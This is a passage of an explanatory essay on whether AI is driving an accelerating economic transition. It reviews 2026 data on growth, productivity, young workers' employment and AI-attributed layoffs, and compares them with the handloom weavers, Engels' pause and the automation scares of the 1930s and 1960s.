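The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. That is fast for a rich country, but it covers only one quarter and is about a fifth of Nordhaus's threshold. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in the same month that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is at the low end of its range for the past two years and gives no sign that productivity growth is accelerating.

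Labour's share of income has changed more. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 may become the first year below half since records began in 1929. Owners of capital receive only part of the rest, since some goes to the self-employed and to taxes on production. This measure of labour's share is also narrower than the one behind the 60% in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. The decline fits Nordhaus's model, but it began before AI could have had much effect.

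Economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, described a "productivity revival" early in the year and told Fortune (2026) about a small group of heavy users who finish in hours what used to take weeks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) consider the overall effect small so far and attribute the recent improvement mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Both accounts can be true, because a few firms can gain enormously without noticeably changing the national average. Brynjolfsson's lab still rated productivity growth as neutral in July.

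### What the figures miss, and when they move

GDP measures what people pay for things, which may be much less than the things are worth to them. If a free chatbot replaces a paid tutor, GDP falls even if the student learns more. A mathematical proof that costs a few dollars of computing adds only a few dollars to GDP, no matter how long mathematicians have wanted it. Some of AI's benefits will therefore never appear in output or productivity figures. But an economic singularity would be hard to miss in GDP, because it would also involve huge quantities of ordinary goods, buildings and machines.

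Slow adoption hides AI's effects for a while. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, reports that only about a quarter of people who use AI do so daily. A net 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. If they are right, most growth in use will have to come from heavier use by firms that already have AI.

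A construction boom has the opposite effect, because a data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not anyone later finds a use for it. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP over the year to the end of 2025, or a little over 0.4 percentage points. Without AI, companies' investment in equipment would have shrunk. A building boom would also produce the Stanford tracker's mild readings for electricity and information equipment, even if the buildings turned out to be a mistake.

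The measures should respond at different times, and each has other possible causes.

| Measure | When it should respond | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Years ahead, if investors expect a Singularity | Government borrowing, central-bank policy |
| Spending on chips and data centres | Years ahead | A bubble, or a race for market share |
| Electricity use and information equipment | While data centres are being built and switched on | Electric cars, ordinary computing |
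| Productivity growth | After many firms have reorganised their work around AI | Other inventions, the business cycle |
| Capital's share of income | As AI replaces workers | House prices, weaker competition, older trends |
| Growth in total output | Last, once AI is a large part of the economy | Recovery from a recession, the construction boom |

Measures of AI's abilities, and of how much it speeds up AI research, should move earlier than any of these. The Stanford lab leaves out such leading indicators as more speculative, and mostly tracks effects that have already reached the economy. This makes its tracking less vulnerable to hype but slower to detect change. In Christiano's example, total growth looked normal until about three years before AI output matched human output, and actual economic statistics also take months to be published and revised. A neutral reading for output in 2026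 is therefore reasonable evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but much weaker evidence that it won't begin by 2030.

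## What has AI disrupted so far?

The best-documented disruption from AI is a shortage of entry-level jobs. Since late 2022, American companies have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties for work that AI can partly do, such as programming and customer service, while older workers in the same occupations have mostly kept their jobs. Economists disagree about how much of this decline in hiring is due to AI. For everyone else, the effect on employment has been too small for several careful studies to detect.

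### Fewer first jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then tracks employment in each fifth by age.

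Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate, there would now be about 110 for every 100 that young people held in 2022. There are about 89, which is 19% fewer. The study's headline figure of 19% is this shortfall, not the fall in employment. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

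Firms created the gap by hiring less rather than firing more. The rate at which people leave jobs, whether they quit or lose them, has fallen since 2022. It fell at least as much for young people in highly exposed work as for those in work AI hardly affects. Base pay has hardly diverged, though ADP's pay figures omit bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now publish monthly updates. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that in July 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline, while in the least exposed jobs it was flat. For people aged 26 to 30, employment fell by 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and rose by 1.8% in the least exposed, so the gap widened slightly faster that year for them than for the youngest group. People who failed to find a first job in 2023 are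 now in their late twenties, and the drop in employment may be moving up the age range with them. The Stanford lab, which updated its own page in October, sees faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34.

The number of missing jobs is still small. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample. A shortage of that size can make it hard for computer science graduates to find work without visibly changing the national unemployment rate.

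### Rival causes

Other things besides AI changed in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March. Technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were starting to cut back, and managers who had got used to remote staff could look for cheaper staff abroad. To test whether such changes explain the employment trends, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how much young people's employment changed in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, then adjust for one other possible cause at a time. The table covers firms with records going back to 2018.

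| Adjusted for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, compared with the least exposed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17 points | −25 to −9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
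| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates do not seem to explain much of the gap. The jobs most sensitive to rising rates are in industries such as construction, where AI can do little of the work. The measure of this sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. But the gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

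Over-hiring explains part of the decline, but apparently only the early part. Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to other occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The remaining 17 took employment in exposed occupations well below its 2018–19 level relative to other occupations. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. These results also count against another possible cause, a 2022 tax change that stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs.

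Offshoring is harder to test, because payroll records do not show which jobs a firm has moved abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues look at whether people can do a job from home, since a firm could probably send such work overseas too. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. However, the economists Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job adverts and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as their payroll data allowed and did not get the same result.

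Education is the most serious rival explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. School closures may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. Or AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that universities teach, and then the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right.

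The timing also makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to AI. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old at the start of 2023, and few firms could have reorganised around it by then. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes the influence of anything that affects the whole firm equally. With this comparison, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes were at least partly responsible for the earlier fall. In their August summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that these within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices since they improved their data processing.

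ADP's clients are not typical of the country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points in the payroll data but by only about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, an increase that could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar figures, 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the bureau changed how it weights its survey.

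Still, AI has probably caused part of the gap, especially since 2024, though the range of estimates is too wide to say how much. Anthropic publishes data on how often users in different occupations hand whole tasks to its model Claude rather than work through them with it. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, by about 10% for each standard deviation of this measure, and the effect shrinks steadily with age. Higher interest rates or poor schooling would not obviously produce that pattern. The decline is also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

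### Studies that find little

Economists can link AI use to individual pay far better in Denmark than in the United States. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, customer support, accounting and teaching. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for daily users.

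The work itself had changed much more. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained staff to use them, 28% of workers used one daily and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote. Users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few switched to raise the average.

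Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not, which is evidence against the view that AI is replacing beginners.

The Danish and American results could both be right. The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much programming alone, and cover only the first year in which the stricter American estimates show an effect. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also different from automating their work. And comparing firms can't detect an effect that reaches all of them. For example, a firm that hasn't adopted AI may still stop hiring beginners because its managers expect to need fewer of them.

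The Budget Lab at Yale looks instead at the mix of occupations across the American economy. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in vulnerable occupations should be shrinking unusually fast. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's first report, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found the mix broadly stable. It was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the difference was small and began before AI was common at work, according to the researchers quoted in Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports similar results in the lab's June 2026 reading, with no sign that people from exposed jobs were staying unemployed for longer.

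This result is compatible with the payroll study, which also finds no widespread job losses. In ADP's data, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% over the period, compared with 6% overall. A shift from younger to older workers within an occupation also wouldn't change the mix of occupations, because a company that hires two senior programmers instead of two beginners still has the same number of programmers.

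Two September 2026 studies of recent graduates seem to disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate shows no significant increase either. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that for new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries.

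Both can be right, because a programming graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, and an average across all graduates dilutes losses in the most exposed subjects. Unemployment is therefore a poor measure of this kind of harm, and people who settle for worse jobs may earn less for years.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds the reverse of the Stanford pattern, with no effect on employment in occupations that use AI heavily but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But the effect is largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there is no significant effect on top earners. Low-paid workers got unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, so some of the decline may be due to those rises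 ending.

### The job market in late 2026

HRD America reported in December that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. That is low by historical standards, but the number of people on payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reported that unemployment was 4.2% in September and that employers added only 29,000 jobs. ADP Research counts 76,000 new private-sector jobs for November, but its count leaves out government. Both the loss of 6,000 and ADP's gain of 76,000 are tiny in a country with roughly 160 million workers.

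Unemployment can stay low while hiring stalls if few people lose their jobs and few new people start looking. People who already have work are fairly safe in such a market, but graduates struggle to find jobs. Any fall in hiring hurts beginners most, so it is harder to tell whether AI or an ordinary slowdown is causing their difficulty.

Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend.

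The two figures measure different things, so the 111,000 difference between them is not the number of jobs AI has created. The first counts people who lost a job at some point in three and a half years, many of whom have since found another. The second estimates how many extra jobs exist now, and these will last only as long as the building boom. The new jobs also go to different people from those who lost theirs. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and few graphic designers can quickly retrain as electricians.

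### Work AI does, work it may do, and work it gets blamed for

A company may cut jobs because AI now does the work, or because its managers expect AI to do it soon. It may also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. People lose their jobs in all three cases, but only the first is direct evidence of what AI can do.

Call centres are probably the clearest case of AI taking over people's work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Moving jobs to cheaper countries would not by itself change the world total much, so the fall suggests that companies need fewer call-centre workers overall, though better websites and ordinary automation could also have contributed.

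The change has been uneven. In the Philippines, where a large industry answers calls for foreign companies, contact-centre and outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, the industry association told The Straits Times. That figure includes firms that do accounting and other office work, so call-centre jobs alone may have grown less. Offshoring can also continue as AI spreads, and a country that gains work from abroad may keep adding jobs even as the world total shrinks. Some workers elsewhere are already worse off. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who leave call centres move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

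Hiring decisions based on expectations of AI began early. In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs that AI might replace, and that about 30% of 26,000 such jobs could go within five years. The models of that time could not have done those jobs unaided, so a beginner who applied to IBM that year could have missed out on a job because of a forecast. If many firms did the same, young people's employment would fall at firms with and without AI, as it did in Denmark, although a cause unrelated to AI could produce the same result.

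Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard. Over two years these programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students, so most of the undergraduate fall came in the latest year. Press reports attribute the fall to AI and the shortage of entry-level coding jobs. That is plausible for undergraduates, but graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, and stricter visa rules may explain some of the larger loss there. Because 18-year-olds choose a subject by guessing what the job market will be like four years later, the fall mostly measures what students expect.

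Layoffs blamed on AI are the hardest to interpret. Goldman's figure of 208,000 depends on what companies chose to announce, and a chief executive may rather tell investors about AI than about weak sales or overhiring. When Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, its memo to staff discussed how AI was transforming business, and many reports linked the cuts to AI. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were driven by the company's culture and not really by AI, at least not yet.

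Companies can also under-report, because a firm that stops hiring has no layoff to announce. Most of the adjustment appears to have happened this way in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of California unemployment claims that found tentative evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs, even though people in exposed occupations in the ADP data were not leaving their jobs more often.

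Workers' own reports give a much larger number. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Across the whole workforce, that would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. But 3% of this sample is fewer than 40 people, so a few careless answers could change the total by a million, and people who lose a job rarely know exactly why. The survey also could not count people who never got an interview. In the same survey, 6% said they had got a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion.

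### Software security and music

AI has also begun to disrupt software security, though the measured harm is still modest. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. News of the flaws got out early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks.

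The known harm was mainly to readers who could not use those sites and to staff who had to install the fixes quickly. AI helped find real flaws, but site owners restricted access because of how they expected attackers to use AI. Those fears had some basis. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The simulation had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access, so the result does not show how often such attacks would succeed against a real company.

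AI now generates a lot of music, but hardly anyone listens to it. The streaming service Deezer said in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks make up only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, typically because someone used software to play a track repeatedly and collect the royalties. If that proportion still holds, people choosing to play AI music may account for as little as 0.15–0.45% of Deezer's streams.

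Musicians bear most of the cost. Streaming services generally pay them from a shared pool, so every fake stream that a service fails to catch takes a little money from other musicians. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which protects listeners fairly well. This policy also partly explains AI music's low share of streams, which might be higher on a service that recommended it.

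## Has technology caused disruption on this scale before without a Singularity following?

Earlier technologies have done far more damage to people's work than AI has so far, and no Singularity followed. In 1820 about 240,000 people in Britain wove cotton on handlooms, roughly one worker in 25, and their real earnings had more than halved since 1806. The shortfall in jobs for young Americans in AI-exposed work is about 0.9% of the jobs in ADP's sample. Americans feared mass unemployment from machines around 1930 and again in the 1960s, and economic growth stayed within its usual range both times. But industrialisation, which ruined the weavers, also permanently raised economic growth.

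### The handloom weavers

Spinning machines helped handloom weavers at first. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labor, but by about 1795 it took 300. The cheap yarn created more work for weavers, and many spinners who lost their jobs took up weaving. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) puts the number of handloom weavers at 37,000 in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Their pay rose so much that even a crude power loom was worth developing. Between about 1815 and 1845, the share of cotton cloth made on power looms rose from 5% to 95%.

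Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that the weavers' weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while cotton workers in factories went on earning about 120. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a week's earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

Power looms can't explain all of this fall, because Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820. Handloom weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so newcomers kept joining the trade while pay was falling, and competition among them probably pushed pay down further. The number of handloom weavers stayed near its peak until the early 1830s. Their pay therefore fell before their numbers did, whereas in today's American payroll data young people have lost job opportunities and base pay has hardly changed.

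Unrest followed, but machines were only one of its causes. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) argue that later accounts have exaggerated how much fear of machines drove the Luddite riots of 1811–16. In Nottingham, workers mostly objected to low pay and to how employers treated them. In Lancashire, machines were a convenient target in such disputes. Only the wool workers of Yorkshire were clearly trying to stop mechanisation. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in the Peterloo Massacre. Much of the crowd's anger came from the poverty of the weavers, but they wanted the vote, which fewer than one man in ten had.

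The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he later changed his mind. By 1821 he was warning that it could do workers serious harm, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour at all. Mokyr and colleagues think he still expected higher productivity to help workers in the long run.

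New jobs eventually appeared because the machines could do only a few kinds of task. Factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new industries needed engineers and telegraph operators. Economists of the time had not foreseen most of these jobs, and many went to the weavers' children rather than the weavers themselves.

### Engels' pause

The weavers were an extreme case, but other workers also gained little. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s.

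| Period | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

In Allen's account, the new machinery raised the return on capital from about 10% a year in the late 18th century to over 20% by the middle of the 19th. Owners reinvested their profits, and once they had built up enough capital to use the new technology fully, wages started to rise with output.

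The main critic is the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. His *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020) corrects the rise in output per worker to about 38% and reports two other wage series that rise by 35% and 47% over the same sixty years. With either of those, the pause nearly vanishes. But Crafts doesn't prefer them to the series Allen used, and his main objection is about prices. Workers spent their wages largely on food and rent, while the price of what they produced, such as cotton cloth, was falling quickly. An employer could therefore have to sell more and more cloth to pay a wage that bought hardly any more bread.

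Calculating labour's share of income requires comparing wages with the price of output. When Crafts does this, labour's share rises slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44%. The share going to profits still grew, but at the expense of landowners. Crafts's method seems better, and it makes the industrial revolution a doubtful precedent for the fear that AI will shift income from workers to owners. Even so, on his figures workers' real earnings rose by less than 12% in the fifty years to 1820.

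Growth never returned to its old rate. Output per worker grew by about 0.25% a year in the late 18th century and about 1% a year after 1830. Income per person in the leading economies grew by about 2% a year in the 20th century. This was a large increase, but it took more than a century and left growth far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%. The weavers' earnings collapsed well before growth reached 1%.

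### The alarm around 1930

In the 1920s American factories were switching to electric motors, and tractors were replacing farm workers. In February 1928, more than a year before the stock market crash, a New York Times headline read "March of the machine makes idle hands", according to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, and many people blamed machines. Franklin Roosevelt did so in his 1932 campaign, according to Portside.

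In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) described "technological unemployment", in which people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary, and predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and people might share out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks. That rise in living standards sounded fantastic during a depression, but it requires growth of only 1.4–2.1% a year. Incomes have since risen about as much as Keynes expected, but most people still work far more than fifteen hours a week.

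The machines were probably not the main cause of the unemployment. Most economists now attribute it to a collapse in spending, and it disappeared when the government spent heavily on the Second World War. Productivity still grew quickly throughout the slump. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, estimates that productivity outside farming grew by almost 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, and credits electrified factories, new roads and a fourfold increase in research staff between 1927 and 1940.

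Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, include farming and allow for workers' better education. They estimate that total factor productivity grew 1.86% a year, compared with 1.98% in 1948–60 and 2.21% in 1960–73. On either estimate, people who said that technology was advancing fast were right, though they were wrong about why so many people were out of work. The fast progress did not lead to a Singularity.

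### The automation scare of the 1960s

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics and activists, warned that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking. It expected the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which it called "cybernation", to produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. It wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

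As evidence, the committee cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year since 1960, unemployment stuck at about 5.5%, and teenage unemployment of around 15%. It argued that true unemployment was higher because people who had become discouraged and stopped looking for work were not counted. It also quoted the Secretary of Labor's remark that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma.

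That remark was decades premature. The journalist Charles Silberman found in January 1965 that no major American industry had a fully automated process, according to The New York Review of Books. Another article in the magazine said the makers of Unimate, the first industrial robot, had sold no more than thirty by 1964. Unemployment fell below 4% in 1966 and stayed there for the rest of the decade. Tax cuts and the Vietnam War helped keep it low, so this wasn't a clean test of the committee's theory. The committee also forecast that productivity growth would accelerate, but it slowed sharply after 1973.

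Nordhaus recounts that Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and economist, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man could do "in our time", yet expected the rise in productivity to be "not greatly accelerated". Nordhaus thinks these predictions conflict, because machines that could do everything people do should speed up growth a great deal. Simon was right about productivity for the next sixty years, but mainly because computers still could not do everything people do. His accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how fast productivity would grow if they could.

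### Computers and the internet

When computers spread, they raised growth only modestly and temporarily. American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, about twice the rate of the previous two decades, and then slowed again. During the boom, many investors believed a "new economy" would grow faster permanently. The Nasdaq share index, which contained many internet companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and unemployment rose from about 4% to just over 6%.

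Internet investors were right that the internet would change daily life, but wrong about which companies would profit and how soon. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.64% a year from 1970 to 2014, compared with 1.89% from 1920 to 1970, according to economist Robert Gordon's figures, which Bakker and colleagues cite.

Some workers have fared badly even without faster economic growth. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work* reports that automation since 1980 has reduced the real wages of the workers it affected. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) compares recent decades in the US with early industrial Britain because in both periods typical wages stagnated while profits rose.

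### Feeling faster

People have often felt that change was becoming unbearably fast. In 1930, Keynes wrote of the "growing-pains of over-rapid changes" and wondered whether society would suffer a nervous breakdown. Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) described the stress and disorientation of people who go through too much change in too short a time. American productivity growth slowed three years after the book came out.

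Such feelings may be accurate about family life, fashion or a particular trade, but they are a poor guide to economic growth. Mokyr and colleagues note that anxiety about technology has often appeared when growth was weak, as in the 1930s and the late 1970s. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, find that economists argue about the subject more heatedly in anxious periods. When jobs are scarce for any reason, new machines are easy to blame.

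### Has the Singularity already happened?

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short post on the website Bactra, the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, and human life changed beyond recognition. Markets and bureaucracies, which Shalizi describes as vast systems for processing information that no person controlled, spread across the world.

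The claim about unpredictability has surprisingly strong support. Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and Karl Marx, among the best economic thinkers of their age, all expected real wages to stay flat under capitalism, Allen notes. Instead, wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900. The economic historian Brad DeLong takes up Shalizi's idea and divides the transformation into two stages, one that opened up new possibilities before 1870 and one that settled the pattern of modern life by 2010.

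Whether Shalizi is right depends on how a Singularity is defined. The industrial revolution qualifies if the word means only accelerating or unpredictable change. It wasn't an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because people designed the steam engines, and it never came near explosive growth. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that no past transition was a Singularity in the strict sense, since new norms and institutions eventually brought each one under control.

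Shalizi's suggestion makes a loose forecast of "a Singularity" more believable but less dramatic. If the industrial revolution counts as one, such a transition is possible, can last more than a century, and need not have a moment that everyone recognises. If Hanson is right about growth modes, it could also happen again. None of this supports the stricter forecast of a sudden runaway.

### Unrest that needs no AI

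Political turmoil may have nothing to do with new technology. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, argues that societies go through long cycles of stability and unrest. Wages fall behind output, so most people get poorer relative to the rich. More people then become wealthy or well educated and want positions of power, but the number of those positions hardly grows. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. Some who miss out turn against the system and recruit followers among the discontented, while a government short of money struggles to respond.

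In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, peaking around 2020. The decade was unstable, and he made the prediction twelve years before ChatGPT was released. Anyone who attributes today's political conflict to AI therefore has to explain why it began years before ChatGPT.

Many historians make the main criticism of the theory, which is that it is too flexible. Records of old riots and incomes are patchy, each country has had only a few complete cycles, and researchers must decide who counts as elite and how much violence counts as a peak. With that much choice, they can fit a cycle to the past without explaining it, as with the growth curves that gave such different dates for infinity. One successful forecast also isn't much evidence, particularly when a pandemic contributed to the unrest of 2020.

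Under Turchin's theory, AI could still worsen a conflict it did not start, because graduates who can't find a first job are the kind of frustrated people he has in mind.

### Is AI different?

Displaced workers have eventually found other work because each machine could do only certain things. AI might be able to learn the new jobs too, as Davidson argued. DeLong's essay for Equitable Growth, *Technological Progress Anxiety*, describes the fear that machines are now replacing human brains, after replacing backs, eyes and hands. Its title mentions "peak horse", which is a worrying comparison. Railways increased the demand for horses to carry goods to and from stations, but lorries and tractors then left them hardly any work.

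AI can also help to design its successor. Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. Steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that fuelled them, and engineers have long used computers to design computer chips. In Allen's account of the power loom, cheap yarn raised weavers' pay, which gave inventors a reason to mechanise weaving. But in all these loops, human inventors had to do the thinking, which AI could take over and has already begun to.

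The speed of change may matter as well. In 1767 the economist James Steuart argued that machines would normally cause unemployment only if they were introduced very suddenly. Power looms took about thirty years to take over cotton weaving, so many weavers could stay in the trade for the rest of their working lives while their children learned another. An AI system, by contrast, can reach millions of users in a day.

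The 1964 committee also thought that machines were catching up with human skills and that the speed of the change set it apart from earlier revolutions. But it overestimated what machines could do at the time. Today's AI writes software and proves theorems, so the failure of the 1964 forecast is only weak evidence against a similar one now.

One better reason for doubt is that economists have repeatedly failed to imagine the jobs that technology would create, so our inability to list the jobs of 2050 proves little. Another comes from a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Allen describes. In it, automation partly corrects itself because the lower wages it causes give businesses more reason to invent new and complex tasks for people. This works only as long as people do some tasks better or more cheaply than machines, and nobody knows how long that will last. Acemoglu and Johnson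 add that workers also need political and bargaining power to benefit, which British weavers lacked.

Even major inventions have taken a long time to affect growth. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but Crafts finds that steam had little effect on British productivity until after 1830. Electricity had its greatest effect on American productivity in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors. AI needs less new equipment in an office than electricity did in a factory, so it could spread faster, but a hospital or a building firm would still have to reorganise much of its work to get the full benefit.

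## Is the present disruption evidence for an accelerating transition, against it, or neither?

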